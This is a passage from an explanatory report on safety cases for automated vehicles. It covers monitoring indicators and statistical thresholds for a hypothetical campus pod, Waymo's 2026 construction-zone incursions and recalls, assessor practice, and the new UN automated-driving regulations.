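| The pods have 20 near misses per 100,000 km | Passes within a metre of a person at more than 10 km/h | 100,000 km, about a month | 35 | Reopen the assumption and limit the pods to 15 km/h |
| The forecasts keep the pods out of heavy rain | Minutes driven in more than 4 mm of rain an hour | One month | 30 | Park the pods on any day with a rain forecast |
| Children rarely enter the pods' paths on ordinary days | Conflicts with children | One month | 5 | Slow every pod to 20 km/h |
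| The pods come to a complete stop at every stop line | Stop lines crossed without stopping | Each event | 1 | Close the route until someone finds the cause |

The engineers should write down in advance what action to take after a bad month. Otherwise, a manager who wants to keep the service running can find a reason to wait for another month's data.

The list of defeaters is a good source of indicators. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) describe a method by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy for finding indicators this way. For each claim, engineers ask what could challenge it in operation and what a monitor would then record.

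UL 4600 distinguishes these indicators from general performance figures, which need not bear on any claim. For example, Waymo said in May 2026 that its vehicles pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. That figure doesn't measure how many of those passages went wrong or set a limit on how many are acceptable. An indicator would count the vehicles that enter closed lanes and include the number at which the company stops driving through construction zones.

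Under UL 4600, a claim is false if its threshold is crossed. That works for the stop lines, but a count of near misses can cross its threshold by chance.

### Thirty-five near misses

The assumed rate of 20 near misses per 100,000 kilometres is based on the 200 that the pods recorded over a million kilometres. In October, they record 35 in 100,000 kilometres.

If near misses happen independently and the true rate is still 20, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k near misses is:

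*e^(−20) × 20^k / k!*

Here k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Adding the chances for 35 and every higher count gives about 0.0015, or less than once in 600 months, so the engineers reopen the assumption.

The count doesn't refute the main claim, since nobody was hurt. But the engineers had estimated 0.7 injury collisions per million kilometres inside the operational design domain and 0.1 after leaving it. If the injuries inside the domain rose in proportion to the near misses, the total would be:

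*0.7 × 35 / 20 + 0.1 = 1.3 injury collisions per million kilometres*

This is above the limit of one, so the engineers slow the pods down while they look for the cause. They first check that an update has not changed how the pods measure distance. Then they count the conflicts. The case assumes about 1,000 conflicts in 100,000 kilometres, of which 20 become near misses. If there were 1,750 conflicts in October, the pods are handling each one as well as before, and the claim about the number of conflicts is false. If there were still 1,000, the pods have become worse at handling them, and the engineers have to reopen the claims about detection and stopping.

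The figure of 0.0015 depends on the near misses being independent. Suppose every near miss involves two friends walking together, and the pods count each friend separately. The engineers would then expect 10 incidents a month, and a count of 35 or more would require at least 18 incidents. The chance of that is about 0.014, nearly ten times as high.

### False alarms and late alarms

Suppose the company watches 40 independent indicators that all behave like the near-miss count, and every claim behind them is true. With a threshold of 30, each indicator has a 2.2 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month. The chance of at least one false alarm among the 40 is:

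*1 − 0.978^40 = 0.59*

Engineers who investigate a false alarm in more than half of all months may stop taking the alarms seriously. Raising the threshold to 35 reduces the chance of a false alarm in any given month to about 6 per cent, but it also delays real alarms. If the true rate of near misses rises by half, to 30 a month, the count reaches 35 in only about one month in five. The engineers would then need about five months on average to notice, compared with two at the lower threshold. They could use both thresholds, watching the recordings when the count reaches 30 and slowing the pods at 35.

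How well a check detects an increase also depends on the length of the counting period. In a week, the pods drive about 25,000 kilometres and should have 5 near misses. A weekly threshold of 13 gives about as few false alarms per check as the monthly threshold of 35. If the rate quadruples after a bad update, the weekly count will almost certainly reach 13 in the first week. But at October's rate of 35 a month, the weekly count would reach 13 only about one week in nine, whereas the monthly count would reach 35 about every other month.

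Herd and Heinemann suggest reacting to a drop in confidence only after it has lasted for a minimum period or number of observations, to avoid switching back and forth. Waiting is sensible for noisy measurements, but it would be a poor rule when a pod drives through a stop line.

Some indicators react too late, however well the engineers choose the threshold. Counts of injuries and accidents are "lagging" indicators, which respond only after harm has happened. If an update made the pods ten times as dangerous as the main claim allows, and the company waited for four injury collisions in a million kilometres before rejecting that claim, the company would take about four months to react. By then, the pods would have injured at least four people.

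"Leading" indicators, such as near misses or low-confidence detections, can warn of a problem before anyone is hurt. Whether they do depends on how closely they are related to the harm, and the near-miss count leaves out anyone the pods' own detector does not see. Ratiu and colleagues, whose work Herd and Heinemann summarise, propose using further indicators to check the first ones. The pod company could put fixed cameras on one path for a week each term and compare the near misses they record with the pods' own count.

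### Dynamic assurance cases

In a dynamic assurance case, operating data update parts of the argument while the system is in use. Herd and Heinemann trace the idea to a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli, who wanted engineers to keep reassessing their confidence throughout a system's life. For the pods, software could replace the assumed rate of near misses with the latest rate, recalculate the injury estimate and use the links between records to mark every claim that depends on it. People would still have to check the reasoning between the claims.

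The engineers also have to decide how much weight to give to old data. Denney and Pai later proposed using counts from operation to update prior probabilities, then passing the results through a model of the system's safety measures to recalculate the risk. The simplest way to update the pods' near-miss rate would be to pool all the data:

*(200 + 35) / 1,100,000 km = 21.4 near misses per 100,000 km*

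The estimate hardly changes, although October's count would be very unlikely at the old rate. Pooling assumes a constant rate, so the ten ordinary months outweigh the one bad month. That is reasonable if October's count was due to chance, but dangerous if the rate changed at the end of September.

### Confidence that falls quickly and recovers slowly

Herd and Heinemann designed an update rule that uses subjective logic's belief, disbelief and uncertainty values and is meant to react faster to unfavourable evidence. They tried it in a driving simulator on software that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites.

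Before the simulated drives, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The usual formulas convert these counts to a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then added some uncertainty because they might not know enough about the quality of the test data.

During a drive, a monitor compares the detector's output with the true positions of the cones within a set distance. If the detector misses at least half of these cones, the monitor counts that camera frame as a violation. After every ten frames, it turns the counts into an opinion about the indicator. Seven good frames and three violations give an opinion with belief 0.58, disbelief 0.25 and uncertainty 0.17.

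The software then updates the opinion about the claim in two steps. It first combines the new evidence with the old, much as pooling does. It then shifts some belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations, leaving uncertainty unchanged. If there are no violations, belief in the claim rises gradually.

The second step accounts for most of the drop in belief. Without the added uncertainty, combining the original test counts with three violations in ten frames lowers the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. The second step then lowers it to 0.72 if the share of belief that moves equals the disbelief in the indicator, 0.25.

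In one simulated scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered. Herd and Heinemann show three other drives. Belief ended lower and uncertainty shrank in a drive with violations, while belief rose in one without any. A short night drive left some uncertainty because it provided too few frames.

These results show that the rule behaves as intended. Herd and Heinemann did not test whether low confidence predicts dangerous failures, and some details of the monitor could make the confidence misleading:

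- A frame with no cones in it counts as a success, so driving along an empty road increases confidence that the detector finds cones.
- A detector that misses four cones in ten in every frame never causes a violation. Belief in the claim would keep rising, although it originally rested on a test in which the detector found 96 per cent of the cones.
- One bad frame gives a disbelief of 0.08 in a window of ten frames but only 0.01 in a window of 100, so the size of the penalty depends on the choice of window.

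The rule also assumes that the windows are independent, although frames recorded a moment apart show almost the same scene. Herd and Heinemann plan to remove this assumption, and they acknowledge that the thresholds may need a lot of tuning. On a real road, the monitor also has no record of the cones' true positions, so engineers would need another sensor, or people to check the recordings, to find cones the detector missed.

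### Waymo's vehicles in construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them twice in 2026 after its vehicles drove into construction zones. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo described the spring events to the American road safety regulator. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) describes what happened in November.

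| Date in 2026 | What the vehicles did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software |
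| 5 November | Three vehicles entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California | California barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from its freeways, citing this event and the next |
| 6 November | One vehicle tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway | Waymo paused freeway rides in all its cities |

Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the day after the events of 19 April and the day after those of 18 May. It attributed the May events to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June.

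In the first version of its recall report, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and new operating procedures but gave no details. The 2 July version is more specific. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them a more appropriate priority and slowed the vehicle when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a vehicle that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. Public freeway rides resumed in late July. Neither version includes test results showing how well the remedy worked.

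After the November events, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard to public safety. It said the vehicles had kept entering active construction zones despite the earlier restriction and corrective measures. Its ban took effect on 11 November and will last until Waymo provides enough evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

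Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It filed a separate recall the same day over how its vehicles respond to people directing traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

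These events do not contradict a claim about the average injury rate. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events behind the November recall, and the earlier recall report mentions none. Waymo's published crash comparison also excludes freeways.

The events contradict claims about behaviour in specific situations, such as the claim that a vehicle recognises a closed freeway lane and stays out of it. Waymo has not published its safety case, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains such a claim. A general statistic would hide this kind of failure. At 10,000 construction zones a day, the seven entries on 18 May were fewer than one in a thousand passages, but each put a vehicle into a lane with active construction.

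The November events also contradict any claim that Waymo's earlier measures had solved the problem. In April the vehicles drove past signs, and in May they drove between cones, so a measure that prevents one error might not prevent the other. The DMV's statement does not explain how the vehicles entered the closure in November, so it is unclear whether they repeated the May error or made a new one.

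A few months without an incursion after a fix are also weak evidence that it works. Several vehicles can make the same error on one day, so it is safer to count days with an incursion than vehicles. Even if none of the 133 days between 25 June and 5 November had an incursion, the rule of three would only rule out a rate above about one such day in every 44. That assumes the amount of freeway driving was constant, but public rides did not return until late July.

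Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is examining whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's vehicles from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. A company that fixes a fault can treat "the fix works" as a new claim, test it before the vehicles return to service, and track it with its own indicator afterwards.

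### Reviewing part of the case or rebuilding it

A fix changes the system, so it can affect claims that were not in doubt. Waymo's update changed the priority of construction zones relative to other freeway hazards, so tests of how the old software avoided the others might no longer apply. A vehicle that slows down because it might be in a construction zone, but isn't, could also surprise the driver behind it.

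Engineers can decide how much of the case to review after a change by checking whether the steps of the argument still hold. If the change affects only the evidence or the numbers, they can follow the links to the affected claims and test those again. They have to rebuild the case if the change introduces hazards that affect the whole argument, alters the meaning of the main claim, or removes the parts they divided that claim into.

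| Change to the pods | Effect on the argument | Review |
|---|---|---|
| A new detector build with the same design | The steps still hold, but old detection results may not apply | Partial |
| A radar that can brake the pod by itself | Adds a way to stop, and a side-claim that the radar and camera do not fail together | Partial, with a new branch |
| A second campus with similar paths and speeds | The steps may still hold, but the hazards, conflict rates and recordings come from the first campus | Partial, starting with the hazard list |
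| City streets at 50 km/h | Adds traffic hazards and injuries to people in other vehicles, and the pod now needs 31 metres to stop | Rebuild |
| One learned model in place of the detector and planner | Engineers can no longer test detection and stopping separately | Rebuild the driving argument |

A partial review can turn into a larger one. For example, if the engineers find a tram line on the second campus, they need to add a branch to the assurance case to cover it.

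Changes made at the same time need particular care because they can interact. In August 2026, CPUC (2026), which regulates passenger services in California, approved an updated passenger safety plan from Waymo. The plan covered a wider service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, both already approved by the DMV. Testing the old vehicle in the new area and the new vehicle in the old area may not show how the new vehicle will perform in the new area. Similarly, the pods' new camera might work well on the first campus, and the old camera on the second, but the new camera could still fail on the second campus if its wider lens picks up glare from a glass building outside the old camera's view.

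Small changes can also add up. Suppose the company releases twelve updates in a year, and each adds 0.03 injury collisions per million kilometres. No practical test would detect an increase that small, so every update passes its partial review. By the end of the year, the rate has risen from 0.8 to 1.16, and the main claim is false. The engineers should compare each build with the one the company first approved, as well as with the previous build. They should also reread the whole case at fixed intervals, even if no single change seems to require it.

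## How regulators and outside assessors check a case

The engineers who reread the pods' assurance case are employed by the company that earns money from the pods, so the university will probably want someone else to check it. An outsider has a few weeks to review work that took years, so they must choose what to examine closely.

### An assessor's work in order

In this invented example, the university hires an assessor, who begins with the scope and version of the case. The case covers detector build 4.2, camera A, the campus paths and rain of up to 4 millimetres an hour. At the depot, she reads the build numbers off the pods and finds two that run build 4.3. The company has to explain this before she can apply the detection results to those two pods. She also checks that every branch of the case uses the 4-millimetre limit, because the engineers originally set it at 8.

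She then reads the argument before opening any test records, since a page of good results can make a weak step look convincing. She writes her own list of ways a pod could hurt someone and compares it with the company's hazard table. At each step of the argument, she asks whether the claim could be false even if everything supporting it were true.

The case has 120 claims at its lowest level, and she has time to trace 20 of them to the raw data. If six claims rest on bad evidence, a random sample of 20 has a 67 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is one in six. She therefore starts with the claims that matter most to the injury estimate, including the dusk claim, because late detection accounts for 0.3 of the estimated 0.8 injury collisions per million kilometres. She then chooses the rest at random without warning the company.

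In the dusk log, the latest report of a pedestrian came at 12.3 metres, 30 centimetres before the 12-metre limit. If the unchecked rangefinder reads 3 per cent too long, the true distance was 11.9 metres and the claim is false, so she checks the rangefinder against a tape measure.

She also traces in the other direction, picking failed tests from the company's records and looking for them in the case. This can reveal results the engineers left out, which she would never find by starting from a claim. In November 2025, Canada sent the group drafting the UN rules on automated driving a paper on verifying the traceability of safety claims (GlobalAutoRegs, *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, 2025). In December it submitted another on how the rules should treat the assessment of safety cases.

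Next, she repeats some of the tests. Replaying the dusk recordings takes little effort and shows whether the log is genuine, but wrong labels would produce the same wrong result again. She learns more from new trials in conditions where she suspects a weakness. If the detector is late for one child in 50, 50 trials with a child-sized dummy have a 64 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Even if the detector is on time in all 50, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of about 6 late reports in 100.

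She also has to find out whether the company does what the case describes. Near misses reached the threshold of 35 in October, so she checks the speed records to see when the company slowed the pods down. She asks the mechanics which claims depend on their work.

Finally, she records her objections, stating for each one the claim, her reason for doubting it and what would settle the matter. She distinguishes claims she found false from those with too little evidence and those she could not check. The company's replies are filed with the objections. She does not design the remedies, because she would then have to assess her own work. The university can approve the service, refuse it, or set conditions, such as no driving at dusk until someone has checked the rangefinder.

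### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. They share a technical basis but differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to turn it into law.

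Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the text on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect after six months, at about the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. Regulation 26 needed only the vote to become an official template, but each country has to make its own rules before anyone can enforce it. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) anticipates broader implementation in 2027.

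The rules apply to systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that hand control back to a person when they leave it. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026).

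| Part of the rules | What the manufacturer has to do | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Run processes that control risk throughout the system's life, including at suppliers | Audits the processes |
| Test environments | Show that simulations and other tests are credible | Assesses their credibility |
| Safety case | Support claims about safety with arguments and evidence | Reviews the case |
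| Confirmatory tests | Answer for the vehicle's performance in the authority's own tests | May test on a track or on real roads |
| Service on the road | Monitor the vehicles and report incidents and trends | Uses the reports for oversight |

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group whose members make most of the cars sold in the United States, reviewed the draft of Regulation 26 paragraph by paragraph. The draft required the safety case to describe the system, set out the safety concept and give the argument, with its claims and evidence. The manufacturer also had to deal with all "reasonably foreseeable" situations. The Alliance objected that this created an "infinite test space" because the draft did not specify how many situations were enough. A late proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs added a description of how the system responds to failures, for example by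 switching to a backup or giving up some of its functions.

### The competent and careful driver

Under both regulations, the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Neither the Alliance nor the consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) thinks the comparison with a human driver is enough without a way to measure it. The Alliance would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until researchers develop better measures.

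GlobalAutoRegs' draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to determine what a competent and careful driver would do. They should explain their method, may combine several approaches, and need not treat any one as better than the others. Under a British proposal from May 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer could compare the vehicle with a reference driver, such as the simulated drivers in UN Regulation 157, or look at the vehicle's behaviour, for instance whether it slows down beside parked vans.

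One of Regulation 157's simulated drivers usually brakes later than the other, so two manufacturers could each outperform a "careful" driver and still meet very different standards. The assessor therefore has to judge whether the chosen driver is careful enough, as well as whether the vehicle performs at least as well.

The draft also included an absolute requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance calls this unachievable because something can block a sensor and a vehicle cannot stop instantly. No amount of testing before release could prove such a claim, though a single collision could refute it. A limit on how often collisions happen, if the manufacturer states one, is more useful to an assessor.

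### Simulations, confirmatory tests and reports from the road

An authority has to decide whether to trust a simulator before it accepts the results. The late proposal for Regulation 26 required manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers, where its limits lie, and the qualifications of the people who run it. The Alliance considers the requirement on qualifications excessive and would rather have assessors look at whether the results are reliable. The pods' simulator supports this view, because its braking was too strong on wet paths, an error that a comparison with track measurements would reveal but the engineers' qualifications would not.

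Regulation 26 lets each country decide whether to run confirmatory tests, so one authority may test a vehicle on a track while another only reviews the documents. The Alliance fears that these tests will duplicate the manufacturer's own, and suggests auditing the manufacturer's testing instead. An audit would be cheaper, but it could miss an error that affects all of the manufacturer's results, such as the pods' rangefinder error.

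After release, manufacturers must promptly notify authorities of critical incidents, report on serious ones within a short period, and send regular reports on trends. The draft's thresholds included injuries that needed medical attention and damage that required a tow. The Alliance argues that these would cover someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy, or a car that cannot drive because of a broken sensor. Consumer Reports, commenting on a possible American version, wants reports to also include, for example, the miles driven, whether the vehicle had left its domain and whether remote staff were helping. An assessor can filter out trivial injuries later but has no way to recover injuries that nobody reported. The assessor also needs the miles driven to calculate an incident rate.

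### Guidance and points left for revision

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance document places explanations and examples beside the text of the rules and adds no new obligations. The UN forum may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Regulation 185 should take effect about two months earlier, so authorities could receive their first applications while the guidance is still a draft.

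The drafting group has already begun to collect corrections. In October 2026, several governments submitted papers, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises:

- The UK found requirements with no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions for assessors with no matching requirement. It also found that the definition of a "critical occurrence" was logically inconsistent.
- The European Commission proposed measurable thresholds for incidents, leading safety performance indicators, and a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.
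- Japan asked how the rules should deal with a single AI model that does all the driving, because investigators may be unable to reproduce its decisions or find the cause of a crash.

The mismatches that the UK found can lead assessors to apply the same rule differently. If a rule has no instructions for checking it, one assessor may demand test data and another may accept an unsupported statement that the system complies.

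The drafters also have to decide who counts as a road user. The advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the drafting group agreed to discuss the proposal further. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafters plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

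### The United States and the United Kingdom

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal regulator, NHTSA, does not approve them before sale but can investigate defects once they are on the road. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specific to automated driving was in force, so no federal official has to read a safety case before a driverless car enters service. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may include a chapter on safety cases, but it is accepting comments until July 2027.

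NHTSA could turn parts of Regulation 26 into American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start this process, and to give reasons if they decide they cannot adopt the text. The Alliance sees a legal obstacle because federal vehicle standards must be objective and concern the vehicle's performance, whereas a safety case is a document. The Alliance suggests requiring safety cases through a separate regulation and checking them by audit, without making companies wait for approval.

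States can act where the federal government does not. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its vehicles had driven into closed lanes. The department was in effect asking for evidence to support a narrow claim. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately reviews safety plans for passenger services.

In the UK, which also belongs to the 1958 agreement, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State authorise self-driving vehicles using much the same human benchmark as the UN rules. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) proposes how a regulator could handle vehicles much like the pods. The manufacturer would submit a report on the vehicle's safety case, and the operator would submit one on the service's safety case. The regulator would read these reports instead of the full cases,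 which might be impractical to examine.

A summary saves time, but its author decides what to leave out. A regulator who relies on summaries should at least be able to choose any claim and demand all the arguments and evidence behind it.

The public sees much less than the regulator. NHTSA's list of the main provisions in draft Regulation 26 includes submitting a safety case but not publishing it. In the United States, federal crash reports are public, but outsiders see mileage and release criteria only if a company chooses to publish them, as Waymo has.

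### What TÜV SÜD audited at Waymo

In 2025 the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme. Waymo reports that the auditors reviewed its policies for creating claims, finding evidence and managing the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that people followed them. The auditors concluded that the programme followed an industry consortium's guidance on assessing safety cases and satisfied ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. A separate audit covered the remote staff who advise the vehicles and included a multi-day site visit.

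Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, described the purpose of TÜV SÜD's assessment as verifying "our methods and processes". This is different from checking whether the vehicles are as safe as Waymo claims. Waymo did not report that TÜV SÜD had recalculated a collision rate or repeated any driving tests.

The company would pass an audit of the pods' dusk test because its engineers followed good practice. They set the pass criterion before the test, kept the earlier failure on file and recorded which data they had left out. But if the rangefinder reads too long, the company's claim is still false. Conversely, a company with chaotic records might happen to have built a safe pod.

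A company can follow its process properly and still overlook a hazard, so Waymo's errors in construction zones in 2026 don't show that TÜV SÜD made a mistake. A process audit is useful mainly because it gives outsiders more reason to trust the company's records and makes it more likely that the company will find its own errors. Checking whether a risk claim is true also requires examining the data.

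### What a readiness percentage shows

PlusAI, which develops driverless lorries, publishes a percentage for its "safety case readiness". Outsiders can infer from this figure that the company has a list of work and can report its progress. If the company doesn't change the list or the counting rules, they can also see whether the work is speeding up or slowing down.

It is hard to infer anything about risk from the share of claims a company has completed. Suppose the pod company has completed 114 of its 120 lowest-level claims and announces that its case is 95 per cent ready. The six unfinished claims might concern door handles, or they might include every claim about detecting people in rain. If the company divides 20 finished claims into five parts each, 194 of its 200 claims are finished and the figure rises to 97 per cent without any new work. If an engineer discovers ten new hazards,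 the figure falls, although the company now understands its pods better.

Even 100 per cent would mean only that the company considered every claim on its own list complete. To learn more from the figure, an outsider would need to know which claims are still open, how much each contributes to the estimated risk, and who decides when a claim is complete.

### Safety cases or fixed tests

Supporters of safety cases argue that no single set of tests can cover machines that differ so much and change so quickly. A campus pod and a lorry on a motorway face different hazards, and a test for a separate pedestrian detector can't be applied to a model that doesn't have one. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the UN approach with a single "bright-line performance metric". The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) also prefers performance-based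 requirements to prescriptive ones.

Consumer Reports accepts that safety cases are useful but warns that, without independent evaluation, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants enforceable standards, outside checks and accessible data. In its survey of American adults, 59 per cent strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless vehicles, and another 20 per cent supported it somewhat.

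A vision test for the pods might use an adult dummy at dusk and require the detector to report it by the 12-metre mark in 30 runs out of 30. Anyone could understand the result and compare it with another company's, and a company would find it hard to argue away a failure. But 30 clean runs show only that the failure rate is probably below about one in ten, and they provide no evidence about how well the detector recognizes children or people in dark coats. The company could also train its detector on that dummy. A test like this can therefore keep some unsafe pods off the paths, but passing it doesn't show that a pod is safe enough to use them.

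The Alliance asks for clear, measurable requirements as well as flexibility, and quotes NHTSA's admission that "the data, methods, and metrics" for such standards do not yet exist. But it opposes a review of the safety case before release. If regulators followed this advice now, outsiders would have neither a measurable standard nor an assessor's verdict until vehicles were already on the road. The Alliance argues that reviews would delay technology that could save lives, and that the draft includes no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal. Both problems are real, but regulators could solve them by adding a deadline and an appeals process.

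Regulators can test specific behaviour even without a general measure of good driving. They could close a lane with cones, or park a school bus with its red lights flashing, and fail any vehicle that enters the lane or passes the bus. Waymo's vehicles have made both mistakes on public roads. Fixed tests suit situations like these, which are easy to stage and where the right behaviour is clear. The safety case would still have to address rare conflicts, hazards that nobody has turned into a test, and the overall injury rate.

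Disclosure is harder to settle. The Alliance points out that a safety case reveals design choices and years of work. It also worries that American courts could use a company's internal safety analyses against it, and asks for legal protection. Engineers might well record fewer doubts if they expected lawyers to use them in court, and a case without recorded doubts is much less useful. But complete protection would also help a company that recorded a serious danger and ignored it.

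Much of what outsiders need is less sensitive than the test logs. The pod company could publish its claims and limits, the kilometres driven, the injuries, and the assessor's unresolved objections. The logs and recordings could stay with the assessor.

### Assessors' skills and independence

Checking a safety case requires people who understand simulation, machine learning, statistics and vehicles. The Alliance argues that no jurisdiction can currently assess safety cases in the depth that the draft of Regulation 26 envisaged, though it has an interest in saying so. The draft did not clearly specify what qualifications auditors needed or how often they should audit. It also required an independent review of the safety case but did not settle whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer.

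The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the company. These reviewers know the system well and can see confidential data, but their employer still gains from an early release. An outside firm has a similar conflict of interest if the manufacturer chooses it, pays it and can replace it next year. Even independence doesn't guarantee a careful review. The Nimrod's independent adviser signed off work without reading it.

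A weak assessor matters more under the 1958 agreement because other countries recognise the approval. During drafting, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities also covered those that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants it. A manufacturer could therefore look for the least demanding authority and use its approval elsewhere. The European Commission has proposed harmonising audits of safety management. Authorities could also plant errors in a safety case, give it to assessors in several countries and compare how many errors each one finds.
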